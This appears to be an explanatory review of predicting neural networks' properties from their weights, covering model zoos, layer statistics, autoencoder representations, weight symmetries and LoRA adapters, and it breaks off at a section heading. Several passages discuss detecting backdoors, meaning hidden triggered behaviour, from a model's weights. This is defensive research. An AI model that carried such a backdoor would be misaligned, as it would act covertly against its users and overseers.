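# Predicting the properties of neural networks from their weights: the limits of small model zoos and the design of fine-tuned model datasets

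## Background: predicting a network's properties from its weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. To train the network, a program feeds it examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, usually many thousands of times. When people share a trained network, they mostly share a file of its weights.

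Weight-space learning is the branch of machine learning that uses such files as data. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, count the geometry of weights and the generation of new weights as parts of it. A third part is prediction. Here a researcher trains one network, the metanetwork, to take another network's weights as input and output some fact about that network, such as how accurate it is, which images it learned from or whether somebody has hidden a fault in it. (The literature also uses the names meta-classifier and meta-model.)

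### What fixes the values of the weights

In a simple layer, each neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and one more learned number, the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. Biases count as weights, so a layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each has 1,001,000 weights. The architecture, meaning the number, kind and order of the layers, determines how many weights there are but not their values.

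Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, wrote the rest of the process as W = A(S, λ). A learning procedure A turns a training set S and a list of settings λ into a weight vector W. The settings include the learning rate (the size of each step) and the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into steps). But A also involves chance, because it draws random starting weights and presents the examples in random order. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, separate these two: they treat the final weights as a function of the starting weights θ₀ and of a term ξ for everything random that happens along the way, down to irregularities in the hardware. Combining the two notations gives

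θ = Train(θ₀, S, λ, ξ).

A metanetwork usually has to recover something about S or λ, or about what the trained network does. The starting weights and the noise also affect θ, but their effects are mostly nuisance variation, meaning differences between weights that carry no information about the property being predicted.

Networks that behave almost identically can have very different weights. In *Model Zoos*, Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset with up to 1,000 random seeds, changing nothing else. The networks' accuracy averaged 92.1% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and pairs of networks gave the same answer on an average of 93.4% of test images. Yet the average cosine distance between their weight vectors was 0.72, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means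 a right angle. Some of that distance is trivial, because renumbering the neurons in a hidden layer changes the weight vector without changing the function the network computes.

To study how the divergence begins, Kwok and colleagues made two copies of a network, altered one slightly, and then trained both on identical data in identical order. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. This sensitivity fell quickly as training went on. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones, though their stability varied considerably by task.

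### The prediction task

Predicting a network's properties from its weights is a supervised learning task. The dataset is a collection of pairs (θ₁, y₁), …, (θ_N, y_N), where θᵢ holds the weights of the i-th network and yᵢ is its label, the property to predict. A researcher trains a metanetwork g on one part of the collection, adjusting g's own weights until g(θᵢ) is close to yᵢ on average, and then judges g by its predictions for networks outside that part. Unterthiner and colleagues used accuracy on test images as the label and squared error as the measure of closeness. For each image dataset, they trained on 15,000 networks and used the remaining 15,000 or so only once, for the final evaluation.

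Two networks that share every setting except the random seed have almost the same label, so if one is in the fitting set and the other in the test set, a metanetwork can score well on the unseen network by identifying its settings. For this reason, Unterthiner and colleagues trained only one network per combination of settings. They also checked an earlier dataset that used three seeds per combination, where the label was the generalisation gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy). The variance of the gap was around 10⁻⁵ among networks that differed only in seed, compared with 10⁻³ across the whole collection. Two metanetworks with the same accuracy may therefore have been tested at very different levels of difficulty. More demanding tests hold out whole training classes, whole behaviours, or every model with a particular ancestor.

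Some labels, such as test accuracy, generalisation gap and robustness to corrupted inputs, are measured on the finished network. Others, such as the number of training examples, come from the training record. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, predicted the optimiser, the type of random initialisation and the image dataset, among other settings. Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, predicted which 50 of 100 image classes a model had learned from. The remaining labels describe behaviour that researchers plant on purpose, such as a habit of flattering the user or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, include backdoor detection among their tests.

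The weights determine some of these labels more firmly than others. For a fixed input distribution, each weight vector has exactly one expected accuracy, so the metanetwork has a definite function to approximate. Inferring training settings from the final weights may not be possible, because different settings could in principle produce the same weights. A metanetwork can predict a setting only to the extent that the setting has a detectable effect on those weights.

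The properties people most want to know are also the hardest to get labels for. Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that anyone who already had a way to determine a property would not need a metanetwork for it. In practice, researchers train models to have the property and hope that the metanetwork also works on models that acquired it some other way.

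### Why read the weights of a model that could be run

The practical case for predicting a network's accuracy from its weights is weak. Unterthiner and colleagues expected that running the network on some spare labelled data would estimate its accuracy very well, and said they mainly wanted to understand training and generalisation. The practical arguments apply to other properties.

One reason to predict a model's properties from its weights is that documentation is often missing. On Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, the uploader can describe a model in a document called a model card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a card for 67.04% of models, with a median length of about 238 words. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated standardised inventories from Hugging Face repositories and found that the model-card part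 was on average 19.51% complete. Someone looking for a model that recognises a certain breed of dog may therefore have no text to search, but the weights are always available. Running the model is of limited help, because the user first has to guess which inputs to try.

Finding a backdoor by guessing its trigger is impractical. If the trigger is a phrase of five words from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10²⁵ candidates. Atkinson's argument for using weights starts from the fact that, together with the architecture, they specify a network's behaviour on every possible input, including inputs no tester would think of. Methods that depend on a chosen set of inputs can miss behaviour that only a rare combination of features triggers. However, a metanetwork may not be able to extract this information from the weights. It learns what backdoors look like from the ones researchers planted, and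 an attacker could plant a different kind.

Testing models directly also takes a long time when there are many of them. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models for 2025, and *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (theCUBE Research, 2026) put the number of public model repositories at 2.96 million in August 2026. Testing each for ten minutes would keep one machine busy for about 56 years, and a new question would mean testing them all again. A metanetwork can be much quicker per model, but someone must first produce the labelled models it learns from, so it saves time overall only when there are many models to check.

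### Weights and responses

Another way to turn a network into data is to feed it a fixed set of inputs, called probes, and record its outputs. Han and colleagues call this "model-free" representation, in contrast to "model-based" methods, which use the weights themselves. In recent work, researchers usually learn the probes along with the rest of the metanetwork to make the network's responses as informative as possible.

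Two networks that compute the same function give the same responses even if their weights differ, so describing networks by their responses avoids much of the nuisance variation in weights. Collecting responses also requires less access than reading weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) infers which language model descends from which using only the probabilities that each model assigns to given texts, and some commercial services provide those without releasing any weights. The drawback, as with testing, is that the description misses any behaviour that no probe triggers.

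Some methods use both weights and probes. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) cites several studies that combine weights with probe responses. Horwitz, Cavia and their co-authors pass probes through a single hidden layer, which requires having the weights. They prove that with enough probes and purely linear processing, this is exactly as expressive as a linear function of all the weights in that layer. Their method is a more efficient way of reading weights, and it does not share the blind spot of methods that observe only a model's final outputs.

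### Zoos, fine-tuning and model trees

A model zoo is a dataset of trained networks, with records of how each was trained. Schürholt and colleagues describe a zoo by the training dataset, architecture and range of settings that generate it. Each of their zoos uses one dataset and one architecture, and varies the settings or the random seeds.

Most people who want a model for some purpose fine-tune an existing one, which means they continue training it on new data. Training from random weights takes enormous computing resources for a large language model. In the notation above, the starting weights θ₀ of a fine-tuned model are the final weights θ from somebody else's training. Subtracting θ₀ from the fine-tuned weights gives the weight difference, which isolates what fine-tuning changed.

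Full fine-tuning may change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains fewer weights by freezing an existing weight matrix W and learning a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. The layer then uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, the correction takes 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. B and A together are called a LoRA adapter, which people often share as a small file without the frozen weights.

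Fine-tuned models can themselves serve as starting points, and so families form. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, introduced the term model tree for such a family. The common ancestor is the root, and an arrow runs from each parent to every model fine-tuned directly from it. Ogawa and colleagues add the condition that every model except the root has exactly one parent, which excludes models made by merging the weights of several others. An invented example:

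```
Root R (trained from random weights)
├── A: R fine-tuned on medical text
│   ├── A1: A fine-tuned on patients' questions
│   └── A2: A with a LoRA adapter for radiology reports
└── B: R fine-tuned on computer code

Root S (same architecture as R, different starting weights)
└── C: S fine-tuned on the same medical text as A
```

A and C were trained on the same medical text but belong to different trees. B started from the same weights as A but was trained on different material. A metanetwork that detects medical training data must produce the same output for A and C and a different one for B, even though A's weights may well be much closer to B's. Two models can share an architecture and still belong to different trees. For example, DINO and MAE, two widely used image models, have the same architecture but separate roots. A network trained from random weights that nobody has fine-tuned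 is the root and only member of its tree.

A model's ancestry is often as poorly documented as its training data. Naming a parent model on Hugging Face is optional, as Ogawa and colleagues note, and the site has no way to check the claim. Ancestry also matters for safety, because a fine-tuned model can inherit its parent's vulnerabilities, and at least one recent backdoor detector performs worse without the weights of the model's ancestor.

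### Size and starting weights

The networks in the 2020 zoos were tiny. Those of Unterthiner and colleagues had 4,970 weights each, and those of Eilertsen and colleagues had between about 20,000 and 390,000. Public models commonly have hundreds of millions or many billions. A linear metanetwork, the simplest kind, needs a coefficient for every weight and every output, so predicting 100 yes-or-no labels for a model with a billion weights would take 100 billion coefficients. Size has also limited more refined designs. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that, with one exception, metanetworks built around the structure of their input had been applied only to networks with tens of thousands of weights; their own new zoos include networks with up to 86 million. Whether a metanetwork fitted to small networks can work on large ones is a separate research question. *Transferable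 Graph Metanetworks* (2026) addresses it for networks of different widths and leaves differences in depth to later work.

The early zoos also differed from public models in their starting weights. Each network in an early zoo typically started from its own random weights, while most public models descend from a small number of common ancestors. Public models therefore differ from the early zoos in both size and starting weights, and either difference could explain why a metanetwork does better or worse on them. Separating the two effects requires small networks that share starting weights and large networks that each start from their own random weights.

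## Studies of small networks trained from scratch

Most later work on predicting network properties starts from the datasets and baselines of four studies from 2020 to 2022. The studies mostly used small convolutional networks (CNNs), image classifiers whose early layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Unterthiner and colleagues predicted accuracy, while Eilertsen and colleagues predicted training settings. Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, first compressed the weights into a short description without labels. A year later, Schürholt and colleagues published *Model Zoos*, a collection that other researchers could use as a common benchmark.

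| Study | Networks | Weights per network | What varied | Property predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unterthiner and colleagues, 2020 | 119,981 | 4,970 | Seven training settings, among them optimiser, learning rate and share of training images | Test accuracy |
| Eilertsen and colleagues, 2020 | About 16,000, saved at 20 points each | 20,000 to 390,000 | Image dataset, architecture and training settings | The settings and the dataset |
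| Schürholt and colleagues, 2021 | About 1,000 to 2,900 in each of several new zoos, plus the 2020 zoos of Unterthiner's group | 100 to 4,970 | Random seed alone, or seed and settings | Accuracy, generalisation gap, training epoch, settings |
| Schürholt and colleagues, 2022 | 50,360 in 27 zoos | 2,464 to 11.3 million | Random seed alone, or seed and settings | The same |

Many of the studies use the same image datasets. MNIST consists of images of handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST of clothing, SVHN of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-10 and STL-10 of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Each dataset has ten classes, so a network that has learned nothing has an accuracy of about 10%, or somewhat more on SVHN, where one class is unusually common.

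### From 4,970 weights to 56 numbers

The best predictor that Unterthiner and colleagues found, which later papers call StatNN, uses no individual weights except a few with extreme or intermediate values.

1. Split the network's weights by layer, and within each layer separate the biases from the rest. Their CNN has four layers with weights, which makes eight groups.
2. Describe each group by seven numbers: its mean, its variance and five quantiles. The quantiles are the smallest value, the value a quarter of the way up the sorted list, the median, the value three quarters of the way up, and the largest.
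3. Put the eight descriptions end to end, which gives 8 × 7 = 56 numbers per network.
4. Fit gradient-boosted decision trees that turn the 56 numbers into a predicted accuracy.

Suppose a layer had just five biases: −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. Its description would consist of their mean (0.2), their variance (0.116) and five quantiles, which in this case are the biases themselves. The same seven statistics describe a group of 2,000 weights.

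A decision tree asks a series of threshold questions, such as whether the largest bias in the last layer exceeds 0.1, and gives a number at the end of each path. Boosting adds up many trees. The first guess is a constant, and each new tree h_m learns to predict the errors that remain:

F_m(s) = F_{m−1}(s) + η · h_m(s),

where s is the list of 56 statistics and η is a small step size. Unterthiner's group tried 1,000 combinations of settings for the trees and compared them by cross-validation, fitting on two thirds of the training networks and checking on the other third.

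They measured success by R², which is 1 minus the predictor's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one no better than the average scores 0. With boosted trees, different inputs gave these scores:

| Input to the trees | Numbers per network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of each layer | 56 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
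| All weights | 4,970 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| Overall size (ℓ₂ norm) of each group | 8 | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
| Statistics of the whole network at once | 7 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| Training settings, without any weights | 7 | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |

Surprisingly, the 56 statistics give better predictions than the 4,970 weights they are computed from. Unterthiner's group suggest two reasons. Computing a quantile requires sorting, which presumably neither the trees nor the neural network they tried could learn to do, and a predictor with fewer inputs needs fewer examples. A third advantage is that renumbering the hidden neurons moves weights around within a layer but does not change the layer's mean, variance or quantiles, so StatNN does not have to learn to ignore this variation.

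### Why so crude a summary predicts accuracy

Much of a predictor's R² on this zoo comes from separating failed training runs from the others. The researchers drew settings at random from wide ranges (the learning rate alone spanned a factor of 100) and kept every network that did not break down numerically. Many of these networks learned nothing. Their accuracies cluster around 10% on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and around 19% on SVHN, which is what a network scores by always predicting the most common class.

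For the same prediction error, R² is also higher when the accuracies are more widely spread. The published errors imply that accuracy has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points in the CIFAR-10 zoo and about 30 in the MNIST zoo. An R² of 0.984 on CIFAR-10 therefore corresponds to a typical error of about 1.5 points, while the higher R² of 0.993 on MNIST corresponds to a larger error of about 2.5 points. These predictions are good, but they would be of little use for choosing between two networks whose accuracies differ by half a point.

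Networks that failed to train are easy to identify from their biases. All biases in these zoos started at zero, so any spread among them comes from training. When Unterthiner's group inspected the CIFAR-10 networks by hand, they found that the range of the biases in the first and last layers often correlated with accuracy. Among networks trained with Adam or RMSProp (two optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight), the largest bias in the last layer was below 0.1 in every network with near-chance accuracy and above 0.1 in all the others. A decision tree can learn this rule with a single split, but a linear model cannot represent such a threshold, and its R² on the same 56 statistics was only 0.727.

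Another experiment shows how little the predictor depends on what the network computes. The group fitted boosted trees to the raw weights of CIFAR-10 networks, then randomly shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer, keeping biases separate. Shuffling scrambles the filters, so a network's real accuracy would almost certainly drop to chance, but the predicted accuracy changed by an average of only 1.3 points. The trees had learned the overall distribution of weights in successful networks, which was enough to predict the accuracy of networks produced by training.

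The bottom row of the table also shows that seven training settings, without any weights, explain over 90% of the variance in accuracy. A metanetwork that could identify the optimiser and the initialisation from the weights could therefore predict most of the variation in accuracy. Weight statistics predict accuracy better than the settings do in all four zoos, but it is unclear from the scores how much of the result comes from identifying the training recipe and how much from judging the individual network. A new metanetwork that reaches 0.98 on such a zoo has matched the weight statistics, which discard nearly everything about the function the network computes.

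### Reading settings and training data from the weights

The settings used to train a network leave recognisable traces in its weights. Eilertsen and colleagues trained 13,000 CNNs with random architectures and 3,000 that shared one architecture with 92,868 weights. They discarded the runs that had failed to learn, so their metanetworks could not predict settings by recognising failed runs. One metanetwork, a deep CNN with about 11 million weights, slid filters along the flattened list of a network's weights. It predicted every setting they tested fairly accurately, except batch size.

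Simple statistics again worked nearly as well as the deep metanetwork. A linear support vector machine, which separates classes by a flat boundary, used 480 layer-by-layer statistics and was not far behind, especially in predicting the image dataset, the optimiser and the activation function (the nonlinear function each neuron applies). The evidence for the optimiser was mainly in the biases of the convolutional layers. The evidence for the dataset was in how sharply the weights of a first-layer filter change from one position to the next, which determines how strongly the filter responds to edges. These statistics do reflect the content of the training images, though perhaps only superficially. Two of the five datasets are greyscale, and the researchers copied each of those images into three identical colour channels. Without colour-changing augmentation, training then pushes the three channels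 of a first-layer filter in exactly the same way, whatever the images show.

The local metanetworks were given only 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of an average network, with no information about their position in the network. They still performed well, and the type of initialisation was the easiest property to recognise. It remained easy to detect after training, although it faded faster in the first and last layers. The four types were very different, and one set every weight to 0.1, so they were relatively easy to tell apart. Even so, the result shows that a trained network's initialisation can be easier to identify from its weights than its training data.

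How well a metanetwork recognises training data also depends on the number of candidates. *MLDS* (2021) describes networks trained on the output of automata, which are simple abstract machines, with 1,000 networks for each automaton. A small neural network given the weights identified the right automaton 99% to 100% of the time with five candidates and 46% of the time with 100, where random guessing would score 1%. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, fell from 99% or more to 5%. Both are untuned, off-the-shelf classifiers, so better ones would probably score higher, but near-perfect accuracy with five candidates is a poor guide to accuracy with 100.

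### Representations learned without labels

A predictor trained on accuracy alone may keep only the few features that matter for accuracy. In 2021, Schürholt and colleagues trained an autoencoder to get a description useful for many properties. An autoencoder consists of an encoder g, which compresses its input w to a short code z = g(w), and a decoder h, which is trained to rebuild w from z. Schürholt and colleagues call the code a hyper-representation.

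The encoder is a transformer, the kind of network that also underlies language models. It receives the weights of each neuron or filter as one item in a sequence, along with their position. Attention layers let information pass between the items, and one extra item, which the researchers call a compression token, gathers up the whole sequence. Its final state becomes the code. Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors,

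L = β · L_rec + (1 − β) · L_con.

The first term, L_rec, is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt weights. The second term, L_con, uses two altered copies of each network. It is small when the two copies' codes are close together and far from the codes of other networks.

The most important alteration is reordering the hidden neurons, which leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer with N neurons has N! orderings, so each trained network yields a huge number of examples without further training. Equivariant metanetworks, developed later, have this symmetry built in. A second alteration sets a random stretch of weights to zero. In a zoo of 100-weight networks, the R² for rebuilding unseen networks was 0.49 without alterations, 0.73 with reordering and 0.84 with both.

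Labels are used only at the end, to fit a linear model that predicts the property from the code. On the zoos of Unterthiner's group, hyper-representations predicted accuracy with an R² of 0.91 to 0.96, against 0.79 to 0.83 for layer statistics and 0.71 to 0.81 for raw weights. Hyper-representations make the information easier to extract, but these results do not show that they beat StatNN. A linear model makes poor use of the statistics, as the 2020 results had shown, and boosted trees reached 0.98 to 0.99 with them. Those trees were tested only on finished networks, however, whereas the 2021 samples also included networks partway through training. For some other labels, the codes did better than both alternatives but still poorly, and their R² for the generalisation gap was between 0.27 and 0.49.

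Raw weights were better than the codes for identifying the optimiser and the type of initialisation. The 2021 paper attributes this to the lack of variety in the older zoos, which it describes as sharing a single random seed. Networks with related initial weights are easy to group by those weights.

### Transfer to other image datasets

Unterthiner and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests on unseen training data. They fitted StatNN to networks trained on one image dataset and applied it unchanged to networks trained on another. The predicted accuracies were off, because a typical MNIST network is far more accurate than the best CIFAR-10 network in the zoo, so they scored the ranking instead. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Within one dataset, τ was between 0.85 and 0.93. Across datasets, it ranged from 0.60 (SVHN to MNIST)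 to 0.80 (MNIST to CIFAR-10), so roughly 80% to 90% of pairs were in the right order.

This is strong transfer, but the new zoos had the same architecture, ranges of settings, and mixture of successes and failures. If large biases indicate successful learning on digits, it is not surprising that they also do so on photographs.

Predictors worked less well on networks of a different size. In a separate experiment, the group trained 10,000 fully connected networks on each of two datasets, with hidden layers of 8, 16, 32 or 64 neurons. A predictor fitted to CIFAR-10 networks of width 8 had a τ of 0.76 at width 16, 0.65 at width 32 and 0.56 at width 64, compared with more than 0.9 when it was fitted and tested at the same width. The group also took a predictor that used only the 14 statistics of the last layer and applied it to 216 much larger residual networks, the best of which reached 93%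 test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its τ with test accuracy was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 for the three widths of residual network. These rankings are better than chance but too weak for choosing a model. For the two wider residual designs, they matched training accuracy a little better than test accuracy.

Transfer nearly disappeared for the generalisation gap, which is harder to predict. In the 2021 study by Schürholt and colleagues, hyper-representations ranked networks from their own zoo with a τ of 0.35 to 0.56. On the other image datasets, τ ranged from −0.04 to 0.39 and was 0.15 or lower in eight of twelve cases. One reason for the low scores is that these networks are too small to overfit noticeably, so the gaps that the predictor has to rank are tiny.

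The other two studies do not answer this question. Eilertsen's group predicted which image dataset each network was trained on, but used the same five datasets for the training and test networks. The *Model Zoos* benchmarks fit and test each predictor on networks from the same zoo.

### Limits of the small zoos

A network with a few thousand weights cannot learn much about photographs. This limited the results in *Hyper-Representations as Generative Models* (Schürholt, Giró-i-Nieto and colleagues, 2022), which used the decoder to generate weights for new networks. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks averaged 48.7% accuracy after 50 epochs (passes through the training images), and networks that started from generated weights reached 48.6% after 25. On STL-10, the corresponding figures were 39.0% and 38.1%. When networks were transferred from STL-10 to CIFAR-10, every method finished between 48.7%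 and 49.2%. The architecture limited accuracy to about 50% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on STL-10, and once networks reached those limits, no method had a visible advantage over another.

They suspected a more basic problem. A network stuck at a high error keeps receiving large weight updates that do not improve it, so its final weights may hold little signal and a lot of noise. This remains a hypothesis, and the *Model Zoos* benchmarks of Schürholt and colleagues fit it only in part. In zoos of the smallest CNNs that vary only the seed, a linear model predicted accuracy from raw weights with an R² of 0.92 on MNIST but only 0.18 on STL-10, as one would expect if the STL-10 weights were noisy. But layer statistics still gave an R² of 0.91 on STL-10, so the coarse signal needed to predict accuracy had survived. A label that depends on finer detail, such as which classes a network has seen, could be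 much harder to predict from noisy weights.

In zoos that vary only the random seed, the finished networks are almost equally accurate. The smallest CNNs on MNIST averaged 91.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Layer statistics still predicted accuracy in that zoo with an R² of 0.987, because the data contain each network at many stages of training, from near-random guessing to the final result. The same statistics predicted the epoch with an R² of 0.978. Since all the networks improve in much the same way, predicting accuracy there mostly means estimating how long a network has been training. The high R² is therefore no evidence that the statistics can identify the best finished network.

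Varying the settings makes the networks diverse again, but it also lets a predictor score well by inferring the settings from the weights. In *Model Zoos*, each combination of settings occurs ten times with different seeds. The data split keeps all snapshots of one network together but not the ten networks that share the same settings, so the predictor's training set may well contain networks very similar to a test network, a problem that Unterthiner's group had avoided. A fairer test would hold out whole combinations of settings, or would report the score of a predictor that uses only the settings alongside that of every metanetwork.

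### What later zoos repaired

*Model Zoos* addressed the limited accuracy of small networks by adding larger ones. A CNN with 10,853 weights raised average accuracy to 61.5% on CIFAR-10 and 47.4% on STL-10, and ResNet-18 did far better on CIFAR-10. The collection varied both seeds and settings, with fixed-seed and random-seed versions for comparison, and stored every network at every epoch.

These improvements only partly overlap. The ResNet-18 zoos, whose networks perform realistically, vary only the seed, and the zoos with varied settings all use the small CNNs. Because each zoo has a single image dataset, the training data can serve as a label only if someone combines several zoos. Every network still starts from random weights, so the collection has no fine-tuned families. The researchers also left out the simplest baseline, a linear model on raw weights, for the ResNet-18 zoos because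 the networks were too large, and reported only layer statistics. Later zoos included much larger networks.

### Forecasting the result of unfinished training

Accuracy is easy to measure once a network is trained, but before then its final accuracy can only be predicted. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (Städeli, Meynent and colleagues, 2026) uses the established task of predicting accuracy from weights to save computation. Someone who trains many candidate networks at once would like to stop the poor ones early, but a network that is behind at epoch 20 may be ahead at epoch 100.

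Their procedure trains a predictor on completed runs and then applies it to new runs from the same zoo. Every five epochs, it forecasts each network's final accuracy, keeps a set fraction with the highest forecasts, and permanently stops the others. The inputs are the accuracy and loss so far, statistics of the weights, or codes from SANE, a successor to hyper-representations that processes a network in short windows so that it can handle larger networks. Schürholt's (2024) doctoral thesis, also called *Hyper-Representations*, describes the development from the first method to SANE. They tested the procedure on recorded training runs from nine zoos, so they could look up how well each stopped network would have done.

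In six zoos of small CNNs, the forecasts barely helped with selecting networks. Keeping the networks that were most accurate at the time of selection lost 0.51 percentage points compared with the best network in the population, and no trained predictor improved on that by more than 0.13 points. Adding weight statistics to the accuracy history made the result slightly worse. The leading networks in these zoos are so similar that the choice among them hardly matters.

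In two zoos of ResNet-18 networks and one of vision transformers, selection by current accuracy lost 6.4 points. Boosted trees given only the history of accuracy and loss reduced this shortfall to 0.51 points, and adding weight statistics reduced it to 0.17. The weights also helped raise the share of the truly best networks among the survivors from 20% to 72%. Most of the improvement in the winner therefore came from the learning curve, which needs no access to weights, but the weights added information that the curve lacked.

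The large gain may come from the wider spread of accuracies in the three harder zoos and not from network size. These zoos deliberately mix networks of very different widths, and final accuracies in two of them have standard deviations of 16 and 23 points, compared with less than one point in the CNN zoos that vary only the seed. Städeli and colleagues also point out that weight statistics may partly reveal a network's configuration, such as its width. In one ResNet-18 zoo, selecting networks by these statistics kept 99% of the best ones, but a predictor given the configuration directly might have done just as well.

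## Theory: different weights that compute the same function

Reordering a network's neurons is one of several symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's function exactly the same. StatNN, the set of layer statistics that predicted accuracy so well, is unaffected by neuron order because it discards nearly all information about how the neurons connect. Later metanetworks use the connections and still give the same prediction for every ordering.

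### Swapping two neurons

Consider a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x − 1) + 1 · ReLU(−x + 4).

ReLU is a common nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. At x = 2 the hidden neurons output 3 and 2, so f(2) = 3 · 3 + 1 · 2 = 11. The table shows how some changes to the six weights affect the output.

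| Version | Input weights | Biases | Output weights | f(2) | f(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1 | −1, 4 | 3, 1 | 11 | 27 |
| Neurons swapped | −1, 2 | 4, −1 | 1, 3 | 11 | 27 |
| Swapped, but with the old output weights | −1, 2 | 4, −1 | 3, 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Average of the original and the swapped version | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 | 10 | 16 |
| First neuron rescaled by 10 | 20, −1 | −10, 4 | 0.3, 1 | 11 | 27 |

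A complete swap only changes the order of a sum, so the output is the same for every x. But the vector of six weights moves a distance of 8.7, more than its own length of 5.7. A plain metanetwork therefore receives two very different inputs and has to learn from examples that they share a label. Averaging the two weight vectors gives a network that computes a different function.

For a larger layer, let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Replace W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. The nonlinear function σ acts on each neuron separately, so

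W₂Pᵀ σ(PW₁x + Pb₁) = W₂PᵀP σ(W₁x + b₁) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁).

The neurons in a hidden layer of size h can be ordered in h! ways, and these counts multiply across layers. Two hidden layers of 32 neurons each therefore give about 7 × 10⁷⁰ weight vectors that compute the same function.

In a convolutional network, whole filters can be reordered. Residual connections restrict this reordering because they add the output of one layer to that of a later one, so both outputs must be reordered in the same way. *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) counts only 12 groups of neurons that can be reordered independently in ResNet-18, which has 20 convolutions. In a transformer, whole attention heads within a layer can also be reordered.

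### Rescaling and LoRA factors

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, and dividing its output weight by c cancels the change. The last row of the table shows this with c = 10. Each hidden neuron can use a different c, so a ReLU network has infinitely many equivalent weight vectors even with the order of its neurons fixed.

Other nonlinear functions have other symmetries. *Improved Generalization of Weight Space Networks via Augmentations* (Shamsian, Navon and colleagues, 2024) lists two for networks that use the sine function. Because sin(−z) = −sin(z), flipping the sign of a neuron's input weights, bias and output weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Adding π to the neuron's bias and flipping the sign of only its output weights also leaves the output unchanged.

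Rescaling also affects StatNN, since it changes a layer's mean, variance and quantiles. But a metanetwork should not always ignore rescaling. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) uses the overall size of the weights as an example of a property that reordering neurons preserves but the network's function does not determine. Size may well be evidence about how a network was initialised or trained, and a metanetwork that ignores every rescaling would lose some of that evidence.

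LoRA adapters have a larger symmetry, because the model uses only the product of the factors B and A. For any invertible matrix G,

BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A).

With rank 1, G is a single number. If B is the column (2, 4) and A is the row (1, 3), then G = 2 turns them into (4, 8) and (0.5, 1.5), and the product is still the matrix with rows (2, 6) and (4, 12). With rank 8, G has 64 entries, and almost any choice of them makes G invertible. Hidden neurons can only be reordered and rescaled because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. There is no such function between B and A, so their eight shared dimensions can mix freely. Multiplying out BA removes the ambiguity but gives up the adapter's small size. Some metanetworks for language-model adapters keep the factors separate and process them in a way that does not depend on G.

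### Reordered copies and alignment

Much of the research on neuron order uses implicit neural representations, which are networks that each store one image by mapping the coordinates of a point to the brightness there. The metanetwork's task is to identify the digit or item of clothing from the weights alone. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

The simplest remedy is data augmentation, which means training on reordered copies of each network, as Schürholt's group did for their autoencoder. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, found that this raised a plain metanetwork's accuracy on MNIST digits from 17.6% to 29.3%. In similar experiments, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, saw accuracy rise from 14.5% to 21.0%. Their plain metanetworks struggled to fit even the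 training data, especially with the reordered copies. Making copies takes little compute, but any practical number of them covers almost none of the possible orderings. The plain metanetwork also needs separate coefficients for every weight it reads.

Alignment instead reorders each network's neurons so that its weights match those of a reference network as closely as possible. This raised accuracy to 59.0% in the experiment by Navon and colleagues. Finding the best order is NP-hard, as *Data Augmentations in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) points out, so researchers use approximate algorithms. Navon and colleagues add that the problem gets harder with larger networks and datasets.

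### Equivariant layers

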